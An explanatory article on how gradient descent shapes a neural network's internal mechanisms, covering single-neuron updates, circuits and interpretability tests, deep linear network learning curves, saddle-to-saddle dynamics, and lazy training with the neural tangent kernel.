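# How gradient descent shapes a neural network's internal implementation of learned functions

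## Networks, gradient descent and circuits: the basics

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, an engineer supplies example inputs and the desired output for each, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in the direction that brings the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The examples specify the desired outputs but not how to compute them. Rumelhart (1986), in an early paper on the method, pointed out that the task does not specify the states of the hidden units, which lie between input and output, so the learning procedure has to determine "what these units should represent".

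Researchers who examine trained networks find parts with recognisable functions. Early layers of image classifiers contain edge detectors, and text models have neurons that track quotation marks or open brackets. These parts form during training without anyone designing them, and explaining how starts with what gradient descent does to a single neuron.

### A network as a formula

The simplest network with something to learn on the inside has two layers. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes

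f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Each term is one hidden neuron. Neuron i multiplies each input number by its own incoming weight and adds up the products, giving wᵢ·x. It then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to this sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outgoing weight aᵢ sets how strongly, and with which sign, the neuron contributes to the output. (Most networks also add a constant inside σ, omitted here.) Without σ, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, however many neurons it had. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, this network has 5,050 parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, many layers, and components called attention heads that move information between positions in a text.

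The loss measures how wrong the network is. For squared error, with y the wanted output,

L = average over the examples of ½(y − f(x))²

The gradient of the loss L gives, for each parameter, the rate at which L changes as that parameter increases. One step of gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its entry in the gradient multiplied by a small number η, the learning rate. As η shrinks, the steps approach a smooth curve that follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ for every parameter θ. This idealisation is called gradient flow. Theorists like it because they can sometimes solve the equation exactly, which is hardly ever possible for a long series of finite steps. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of examples, so a result about gradient flow still needs checking against an actual run.

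A network's weights are initialised before training, usually by drawing each one at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of that curve helps determine whether the network's internal features change a lot during training (the rich regime) or hardly at all (the lazy regime).

Many training recipes add weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero. In its simplest form, each training step also multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the limiting case where weight decay is vanishingly weak and training continues forever. The network first reduces the loss as far as it can, then shrinks its parameters while the loss stays the same. Weight decay can therefore keep reorganising a network whose answers are already right.

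### How one neuron learns

The update of a single neuron's incoming weights follows from the chain rule. Write e = y − f(x) for the output error on one example. Raising the output by a tiny amount lowers the loss on that example at rate e. Changing the incoming weights wᵢ changes the output at rate aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current input. Multiply the two and average over the examples:

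dwᵢ/dt = average of e × aᵢ × σ′(wᵢ·x) × x

The outgoing weight has a shorter rule:

daᵢ/dt = average of e × σ(wᵢ·x)

So the incoming weights move towards inputs on which the output is too low and away from those on which it is too high, or the reverse if aᵢ is negative. Only examples where the activation function has a nonzero slope contribute to the update, so a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every example gets no update.

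Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron with incoming weights w = (0.5, 0.25) and outgoing weight a = 0.1, and is trained on one example, x = (1, 2), with a target output of 1. The neuron's activation is 1, so the output is 0.1 and the error is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to (0.509, 0.268) and a to 0.19, which roughly doubles the output to 0.199. On the next step the error is smaller, about 0.80, but the incoming weights change about 1.7 times as much because a has nearly doubled.

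While weights are small and errors large, a neuron generally learns faster the more it already affects the output. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive the rate for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. A neuron's overall size s grows at a rate proportional to s^(κ−1) times how well its output matches the remaining error. The value of κ depends on the activation function. It is 2 for functions that are roughly linear near zero and 3 for one that squares its input. With κ = 2, growth is exponential, and halving the initial size adds a fixed amount of time before the neuron noticeably affects the output. With κ = 3, halving the initial size roughly doubles that time. Small random differences at the start can therefore determine which neuron learns a given part of the function and when, and the loss may stay nearly flat for a long time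 before it drops.

The two rules also tie the layers together, because a neuron's outgoing weight appears in the update of its incoming weights, and the incoming weights determine the activation that drives the outgoing weight's update. For ReLU neurons under gradient flow, the difference between aᵢ² and the summed squares of the incoming weights stays exactly constant, so the two layers have to grow together. Different neurons affect each other only through the error e, as Kunin and colleagues note. Once one neuron accounts for part of the target, that part disappears from the error and no longer drives the other neurons. In deeper networks, the update rule for incoming weights has the same form, with aᵢ replaced by the combined effect of all paths from the neuron to the output.

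Gradient descent also preserves symmetry between neurons. If two neurons start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive equal updates and stay identical. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves this under gradient flow for ordinary neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads. It also proves that a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero, provided its activation function is zero at zero. Both results hold for any training data. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a two-neuron network, a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x). If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂ at the start, gradient flow preserves both equalities for any training examples and any loss. A network restricted in these ways behaves like a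 narrower one.

This happens because swapping two neurons leaves the network's function unchanged. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) extends the result from gradient flow to ordinary gradient descent and to Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. With either method, swapping two neurons before an update gives the same result as swapping them afterwards. Random initialisation gives the neurons of a layer different starting weights. Without it, they would stay identical and could never specialise.

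### Same answers, different workings

A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, and its implementation is how it computes that mapping. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and two networks can implement the same function differently.

In addition modulo 5, only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table can answer the 25 possible questions by storing each answer separately, and a rule can answer them by adding the numbers and taking the remainder. Because both methods give the same answers, we can only distinguish them by tampering with how the answers are produced. Corrupting one entry of the table makes one answer wrong, while corrupting the rule causes errors across the whole set of questions.

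Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, quantifies this by counting the independent ways small changes to a mechanism can alter its predictions. In this version, each system scores every candidate answer, and the scores become probabilities. The table stores five scores for each of 25 questions. Adding the same constant to all five scores for a question doesn't change the probabilities, so the table allows 4 × 25 = 100 independent changes. The rule uses one set of five scores for all questions, shifted to fit each sum, so it allows only 4. For addition modulo 11, the counts are 1,210 for the table and 10 for the rule.

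We cannot tell from the count which of the two a trained network contains. When Lžičař trained small networks to perfect accuracy and let all their parameters vary, the count matched the table's number, but so did the count for untrained random networks. The count also depends on which changes the experimenter allows. To find out what training produced, we need evidence from inside the network.

### Features and circuits, and how researchers test for them

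A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. It may be represented by a single neuron, such as one that is active whenever the text mentions the colour blue, or by a direction, which is a fixed weighting of many neurons whose weighted sum shows how strongly the property is present. The term is used loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things called features. Researchers came to favour directions because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that split activations into many directions, few of which are active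 at once.

A circuit is a set of connected features and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. It also says that a feature should correlate with some property of the input, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour connected with that property.

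Reading the weights is the most direct test. In the first layer, a neuron's incoming weights show which inputs it responds to, and in small networks researchers can sometimes trace the computation through to the output. Deeper in a large network, the weights connect neurons whose meaning is unclear, so researchers study the activations instead. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict a property from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

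Researchers intervene on a network's components to find out what they do. In ablation, they remove a component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and check what the network can no longer do. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace the activations of chosen components with those from a second "donor" input, and check whether the output becomes the one the donor calls for. If it does so reliably, those components carry the information that determines the answer.

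He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, used interchange interventions to look for the smallest set of components sufficient to carry a network's answer. Two training runs of one language model, differing only in random seed, reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task, but one needed a single attention head to carry the answer and the other needed five. In a small recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step), the smallest set shrank from four neurons to three between two checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, while accuracy stayed at or near 100%. A loss curve would not have shown this change in implementation, because the function barely changed.

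These tests have known weaknesses. Networks often contain backup components that take over when another part fails, so an ablation that does no damage is poor evidence that a component was idle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists these backups among the difficulties for automated circuit searches. A search can also return circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Small samples can cause errors too. In experiments by He and colleagues, relying on simple estimates from 100 prompts meant accepting false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time. I would trust a circuit most when the weights, ablations and interchange results all agree, which so far happens mainly in small networks.

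### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Expressive power is the range of functions a network can represent with some setting of its parameters. It rarely limits what a network learns. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams observed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986) that enough hidden units with the right connections can produce any mapping from input to output, and universal approximation theorems later made such claims precise.

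Learnability is whether gradient descent reaches a good setting of the weights with realistic data and time. The symmetry result shows that a network may be unable to learn much of what it can express. If a two-layer network has a thousand neurons that all start with identical weights, it can still express as much as any other network of its size, because the good settings still exist. But gradient descent will only produce functions that a single neuron could compute.

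That example is artificial, and random initialisation fixes it. In harder cases, the weights start out random and a good solution exists, but training still takes extremely long to find it or never does. Simon and colleagues consider it apparent that deep networks are expressive enough, but unclear how training selects a good function from such an enormous class and why simple gradient methods suffice. Both questions are about how random weights become a working mechanism. An answer should also explain why networks that could represent almost anything learn some functions easily and others hardly at all.

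### Two research traditions

Two groups of researchers study how gradient descent shapes a network's internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine networks after training, or at checkpoints during it, and try to identify their features and circuits. Researchers working on the mathematical theory of training start from the update equations and derive their effects, usually in networks simple enough to solve. Simon and colleagues, theorists who call their field "learning mechanics", compare interpretability to biology and the theory to physics.

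Interpretability and theory each lack something the other has. Interpretability can identify a particular neuron as a wheel detector, but Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative. It also rests on assumptions that may fail, such as that features are directions and that circuits occupy a limited set of components. Theory could establish when those assumptions hold, but much of it assumes random inputs with none of the structure of language or images, and equations about weights do not explain what a neuron means.

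Theorists and interpretability researchers even differ in vocabulary. For theorists, feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change from their initial values. An interpretability researcher would also want to know what the new activations represent, and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among the field's open problems. The most productive exchanges between the two traditions have come when interpretability researchers found a specific mechanism and theorists then tried to derive it. Two examples are the wave-like features that networks develop for modular addition and the induction heads that language models use to continue repeated text.

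## Deep linear networks: learning one component at a time

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions, so it is a chain of matrix multiplications. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ turns the input into hidden activations and W₂ turns those into outputs. The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so a one-layer model can reproduce the network's outputs exactly. The same is true for any number of layers, so depth adds no expressive power.

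Depth changes how the network learns, because gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately while the loss depends on their product. In the smallest example, the network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b. The output abx is linear in x, but the squared error contains (ab)², and the gradient for each weight depends on the other weight. The training equations are therefore nonlinear, and for a long time nobody had solved them in general. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved them for a family of starting weights, and most later work on the subject builds on their solution.

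### One component, solved exactly

Suppose the desired output is s times the input, and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then (s − ab)²/2, and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b makes their right-hand sides equal. So a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Saxe and colleagues trace this conserved quantity to a symmetry in the loss, which stays the same when a is doubled and b is halved because their product doesn't change.

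As with the ReLU neurons of the previous section, training conserves the difference between the two layers' squared weights, a² − b². If s = 4 and both weights start tiny and positive, their squares stay almost equal and both weights end near 2. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, the difference stays at 9 and training ends with a ≈ 3.24 and b ≈ 1.23, so the weight that started smaller changes more. For full matrices, the conserved quantity is W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ.

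Now let the two weights start equal and write u = ab for the strength of the connection from input to output. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and since a² = b² = u,

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u means that a weak connection grows slowly however large the error is. At first u grows exponentially at rate 2s, from a value too small to affect the loss, and then it levels off as it approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, and the time to get from u₀ to u is

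t = (1/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

With u₀ = 0.001, the connection reaches half its final strength at t = (1/8) ln 3999 ≈ 1.04 for s = 4 and at t = (1/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45 for s = 1. The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength takes about 0.55 time units for s = 4 and 2.2 for s = 1. The learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s, with a logarithmic correction for the starting size.

### From one number to a matrix

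A network with many inputs and outputs has to learn many such connections at once. Saxe and colleagues made two assumptions under which each connection is learned independently of the others.

The first is whitened inputs, meaning that all input features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The training equations then depend on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the examples. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components. Each component links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strong that link is in the data.

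*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with a network that receives the name of a living thing (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties. One component separates animals from plants. Weaker components separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

The second assumption in the 2013 solution is that the starting weights put the components in perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. In general, the components interfere with each other because they share the same hidden neurons, and training pushes them towards perpendicular directions. If they start out perpendicular, the interference terms are zero and stay zero, so each component follows the equation for u with its own value of s.

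Suppose a network has two components to learn, of strength 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The loss begins at about 8.5 and falls to 0.49 by t = 1.5. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the weak component, which has reached only 2% of its full strength. The loss is still 0.45 at t = 2, and the second big drop comes after t = 3.

An aligned start is artificial because constructing it requires knowing the answer. So Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights, using 32 inputs whose 1,000 output features came from a branching tree. The simulated curves stayed close to the formula, though the interference delayed them somewhat. A network with S-shaped tanh activation functions followed similar curves on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

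In this solution, each input's hidden activation along a component's direction is proportional to √u, so the hidden layer starts with almost no distinctions between inputs and acquires them one by one. Animals and plants separate first, and the canary and the salmon separate later. These distinctions come from the data, but the hidden directions that represent them depend on the random initialization. A typical neuron contributes to several components, so ablating it would damage all of them. The network has a direction that separates animals from plants, but probably no single "animal neuron."

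### Saddle points and the greedy low-rank bias

The plateaus in the loss correspond to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle because the loss falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. With several components, there is also a saddle wherever the network has fully learned some of them and has zero weights for the rest. Training from small weights starts near the saddle at the origin, leaves it along the strongest component, and approaches the saddle where only that component is present. It then does the same with the next component, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Two-layer linear networks have no bad local minima, so a plateau slows training but doesn't stop it permanently.

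The rank of a matrix is the number of independent components it has. If training stops on the second plateau, the network's matrix has rank 1, and with whitened inputs it is the best rank-1 approximation to the target. The network first learns the component that reduces the loss fastest and adds another only later, which theorists call a greedy low-rank bias. Simon and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this bias helps generalisation, since signal tends to be in the strong components and noise in the weak ones. They also report that small initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the bias.

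The effect of depth follows from the same calculation. With L layers that all start with equal weights, the equation for u becomes

du/dt = L × u^(2−2/L) × (s − u)

For L = 1 the factor u disappears and the equation is du/dt = s − u. For L = 3 the factor is u^(4/3), which is even smaller than u when u is small. The table gives the time a component takes to reach half its final strength, calculated from these equations. Every weight starts at either 0.032 (which gives u₀ = 0.001 with two layers) or 0.001.

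| Layers | s = 4, start 0.032 | s = 1, start 0.032 | s = 4, start 0.001 | s = 1, start 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 7.77 | 30.8 | 250 | 999 |

With two layers, the wait before a component rises grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, whereas with three it is inversely proportional to the starting weight. The rise itself doesn't get longer. In the three-layer network, the strong component goes from 10% to 90% in about 0.3 time units, even after a wait of 250. So smaller starting weights and more layers widen the gaps between components and make each drop in the loss look more abrupt.

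Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, attribute the difference to the shape of the loss around the origin. With two layers, the loss curves downward in some directions. With L layers, the first L − 1 derivatives vanish there, so the loss is much flatter for deeper networks.

Deep networks can avoid long plateaus if each layer starts as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Every component then starts with a strength near 1, far from the saddle at the origin. Saxe and colleagues found that with this initialization, the number of training steps hardly depends on depth. They tested this on images of handwritten digits.

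### The same function by another path

In the one-layer row of the table, each component follows s(1 − e^(−t)) if it starts at zero, with no initial plateau. Strong and weak components therefore reach half strength at the same time, t ≈ 0.69. The one-layer and two-layer models end up with the same matrix if they are trained to convergence on the same whitened data and the hidden layer is wide enough to hold every component.

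During training, the two-layer network can make errors that the one-layer model never makes. In the example with the four living things, its estimate that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls, because it learns to group the salmon with the canary before it learns what separates a fish from a bird. Saxe and colleagues prove that in a one-layer model every such estimate moves steadily towards its correct value. In the two-layer network, reducing the total error as fast as possible can temporarily increase the error on one property.

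Since the two models can express exactly the same functions, expressive power cannot explain any of these differences. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) accordingly describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning dynamics. They can show that a trained network may be missing a component well within its expressive power because training stopped before reaching that component. However, deep linear networks cannot compute nonlinear functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on", so they cannot show how training finds a circuit for one.

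When more than one solution fits the data, the training path can also determine which one the model reaches. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has known entries 1 and 2 in the top row, 2 in the lower left and an unknown entry in the lower right. A one-layer model trained on the known entries gets no gradient for the unknown one, so that entry stays at its starting value. A two-layer linear network with very small initial weights grows a single component first, which leads it toward 4, the only value that makes the matrix rank 1. Both models can represent either answer. Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer network on a similar problem with a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 and saw three plateaus, one for each saddle on the training path.

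### Other starting points and correlated inputs

Jacot and colleagues proved part of this without the special assumptions. They showed that training from small random weights leaves the origin along a path of rank 1 and approaches a rank-1 saddle. This happens with probability 1 in networks of up to three layers and with probability at least one half in deeper ones. They conjectured that the later steps follow the same pattern. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes the entire sequence of saddles and jump times, but only for networks in which each input has its own chain of weights.

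Unequal layers are easier to handle. Write λ for the conserved difference a² − b². Some algebra turns the general equation for u into

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) × (s − u)

If λ = 0, this is the S-curve from before. If λ is much larger than u, the square root is almost constant and the component approaches s exponentially, at a rate that no longer depends on s. A large imbalance between the layers therefore makes a two-layer network learn like a one-layer model, even with the same depth and data. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the corresponding matrix equations exactly for two-layer networks, without requiring an aligned start, and shows that the layer with small initial weights acquires the structure of the task while the layer with large ones stays generic. The solution still requires whitened inputs and a uniform imbalance across the hidden layer. *Deep Linear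 Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) also drops the alignment assumption, and describes very wide networks of any depth trained on large amounts of random data.

The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to drop. When inputs are correlated, even a one-layer model learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, because those directions produce larger gradients. In deeper networks this effect combines with the effect of depth, and *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that closed-form solutions for the weights then become intractable. For two layers and vanishingly small initial weights, Kunin and colleagues conjecture the order and timing of the steps using their alternating gradient flows, an approximation described in the section on modular addition. Their simulations agree with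 the conjecture, but it has not yet been proved. The greedy order from small weights therefore looks considerably more general than the exact S-curves, which describe a special case.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Parts of this picture also hold for networks with activation functions. Zhang and colleagues recently proved that any point where a narrow network stops learning also exists in every wider network of the same design, usually as a saddle. Nonlinear networks therefore have the same sequence of saddles, ordered by the number of effective neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads instead of by rank. The researchers trained six small architectures, including ReLU and attention models, and all six paused at a solution that one unit could compute before reaching one that needs two.

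But the cause of the pauses differs between architectures. In linear networks, the pauses come from the data, because the strongest component outgrows the others if its singular value is clearly larger. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with initial weights of size ε, the second component has reached a size of only about ε^(1−s₂/s₁) when the first is fully grown. For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.006 if s₂ is a quarter of s₁, but 0.5 if s₂ is nine tenths of s₁, so in the second case the two steps blur into one. In networks whose neurons square their input, the stages come from the random initialization instead, because small differences in the neurons' initial size become large differences in timing.

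For deep nonlinear networks, the firmest results concern the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study smooth activation functions that are roughly linear near zero. With these functions, the layers do not stay exactly balanced. The rate of drift depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which is zero for a linear function and about −0.0007 for tanh at z = 0.1. While activations are small, the layers stay nearly balanced and the linear calculation nearly holds. The length of the plateau then depends on how many layers start with small weights, whatever the total depth. With two such layers, it grows logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. With r ≥ 3, it grows in proportion to 1/ε^(r−2), which matches the table. In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each number of layers, and the formula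 closely predicted the waiting times at other starting sizes.

Rawal and DeWeese also show that a network with a single output begins learning all the nonlinear features of a target together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the first saddle. It does not pick them up one by one, with a separate drop in the loss for each. The linear theory suggests an explanation. With one output, the input-output correlation matrix has a single row and therefore only one component. Near the origin, the network responds only to the linear part of the target, which merges all the features into one direction.

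ReLU needs separate treatment because its kink at zero rules out a linear approximation there. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) finds a weaker form of the low-rank bias. In the direction that leaves the origin fastest, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so at least twice as large at layer 16. The dynamics after the first escape are much less certain. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. The theory by Rawal and DeWeese also requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target. Without it, the term that drives their networks away from the origin vanishes, as it does in a linear network.

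## The same network with large and small outputs: when training changes features

A deep linear network learns like a one-layer model when there is a large imbalance between its layers. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant has a similar effect in almost any architecture. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called the result lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The network fits its training examples while its weights, and the features they compute, barely change.

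### Three teacher neurons and 200 student neurons

In a teacher-student experiment, a fixed "teacher" network supplies the target outputs and training adjusts a "student" to match them. The experimenter knows the teacher's neurons, so it is easy to check whether the student has found them. Simon and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments by Chizat and his co-authors with the student

f(x) = (α/n) × [a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙReLU(wₙ·x)], n = 200

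and a teacher with three ReLU neurons. The inputs have two dimensions, so each neuron's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow on a page. With α = 0.1, the student's arrows grow a lot during training and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

The outgoing weights can absorb the multiplier α, so both students can represent the same functions. They differ only in where training starts and how it proceeds.

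The original experiment used 20 student neurons and 15 training points, and varied the size of the initial weights instead of α. Doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four, so large initial weights act like a large α. Training reached nearly zero loss with both small and large initial weights. Chizat and colleagues paired the neurons so that their outputs cancelled at the start. Without this pairing, large initial weights also produce a large random initial output, and the neurons have to move a little more to undo it.

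### Why a large multiplier keeps the weights still

A network with two weights shows the difference. The incoming weight w and the outgoing weight a both start at 1, and the only training example has input 1 and target 1. The output, measured from its starting value, is g = α(aw − 1), so fitting the example requires aw = 1 + 1/α. The two weights receive equal updates, so each ends at √(1 + 1/α). Each weight grows by 1.65% when α = 30 but more than triples, to 3.32, when α = 0.1.

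The multiplier also changes the course of learning. Gradient flow gives da/dt = αw(1 − g) and dw/dt = αa(1 − g), and the product rule then gives

dg/dt = α²(a² + w²)(1 − g) = 2α²(1 + g/α)(1 − g)

The factor in front of the error 1 − g measures how strongly the output responds to training. For α = 30, this factor grows by only 3.3% over the whole run, so the error decays almost exponentially, as in a one-layer model. For α = 0.1, it grows elevenfold, so learning speeds up about threefold before the shrinking error slows it down, much as in the S-shaped learning curves of deep linear networks.

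Chizat and colleagues turned this into a general criterion. Training is lazy if the loss can fall a long way before the network's derivatives change much, which is guaranteed when

κ = (distance from the target) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the second derivatives by α and the squared first derivatives by α², so κ shrinks in proportion to 1/α, provided the initial output stays bounded. In the two-weight model κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.017 for α = 30 and 5 for α = 0.1. For smooth models that start with zero output, they proved that the distance the weights move over a fixed training time also shrinks as 1/α.

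### The neural tangent kernel

If the weights barely move, the network's output is close to its first-order approximation around the initial parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + sum over parameters p of (θₚ − θₚ at the start) × ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θₚ

In learning with fixed features, each derivative on the right is a fixed function of the input, and training only adjusts its coefficient. The student above has 600 parameters and therefore 600 such functions. For an outgoing weight, the function is the neuron's initial activation. For an incoming weight, it is one input coordinate, set to zero on inputs where the neuron was initially inactive. The model can still fit curved functions of x because the fixed features are nonlinear.

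In the two-weight model, the approximation omits only the product of the two weight changes. This product contributes 0.8% of the final output for α = 30 and 54% for α = 0.1.

The fixed features also determine how learning one example affects the others. Write ∇f(x) for the list of all derivatives at input x, and eᵢ for the error on example i. Gradient flow changes the parameters by the average of eᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so by the chain rule

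df(x)/dt = average over the examples of K(x, xᵢ) × eᵢ, with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and here K(x, xᵢ) is how much correcting an error on xᵢ shifts the output on x. The equation is exact for any network under gradient flow, as long as K is computed from the current weights. In lazy training, K keeps its initial values.

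For a very wide two-layer ReLU network with random weights and inputs of length 1, formulas that Chizat and colleagues give for the two layers add up to

K = [2(π − φ)cos φ + sin φ] / 2π

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. So K is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs. The target does not appear in the formula. A lazy network of this kind will generalise from one input to another in the same way whether the task depends on all the input coordinates or on one.

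Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The error then splits into components called eigenfunctions, which are patterns across the inputs, and each component shrinks exponentially at its own rate. A lazy network therefore learns some components before others, as a deep linear network does. But its components and their speeds depend on the inputs, the architecture and the initial scale rather than on the task, and its training has no plateaus.

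### Two infinite-width limits

As a layer gets wider, the sum over its neurons must be scaled down to keep it from growing without limit. A designer can multiply the sum by 1/√n or by 1/n, where n is the number of neurons, and this choice determines whether training changes the features.

With the 1/√n scaling and weights of typical size 1, the neurons' initial contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so the output also has a typical size of 1. The gradient for each incoming weight contains the factor 1/√n, so one training step changes the weight by about 1/√n. The neuron's contribution to the output is scaled by the same factor, so it changes by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Gradient descent pushes all n contributions in the same direction, so together they change the output by about 1. As n grows, the change in each neuron approaches zero, but the output still changes by about 1.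 With 10,000 neurons, each weight changes by about 0.01 and each contribution by about 0.0001.

With the 1/n scaling, the gradient for each incoming weight is about 1/n, and the designer multiplies the learning rate by n to compensate. Each incoming weight then moves by about 1, each neuron's contribution to the output changes by about 1/n, and the output again changes by about 1. The features therefore move however wide the layer is. The initial output is about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the network has to build its function by changing its neurons.

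In the student's formula, α = 1 gives the 1/n scaling and α = √n gives the 1/√n scaling. With 200 neurons, √n is about 14, so one of the two runs has α below 1 and the other has α above 14.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered every way of scaling the initial weights, multipliers and learning rate as powers of the width. They proved that if the outputs change during training and nothing diverges, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, where a more general fixed operator replaces the kernel.

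In the limit where the kernel stays fixed, pretraining is useless because a new output layer does no better on the pretrained features than on random ones. Yang and Hu illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word from its neighbours in text. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, while cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit.

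### Which regime describes practical networks

With the usual random initialisation, an infinitely wide network reaches the kernel limit if the learning rate is small enough to keep it stable. But real networks have finite width and can learn features with the same initialisation. Chizat and colleagues tested how far real networks are from the lazy regime by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised α, the accuracy of the convolutional network VGG-11 dropped and then levelled off. In a second test, they widened two architectures and set α to 10⁷. The lazy versions classified 61.7% and 56.7% of test images correctly, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% for ordinary training. Older linear methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

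These numbers make fixed features look worse than they are, because the lazy networks also failed to fit the training images, reaching accuracies of only 61.0% and 55.0% on them. The networks had more than enough parameters to fit these images, but many eigenvalues of the kernel were tiny, so training would have taken extremely long to reduce the corresponding errors. Another group's linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10.

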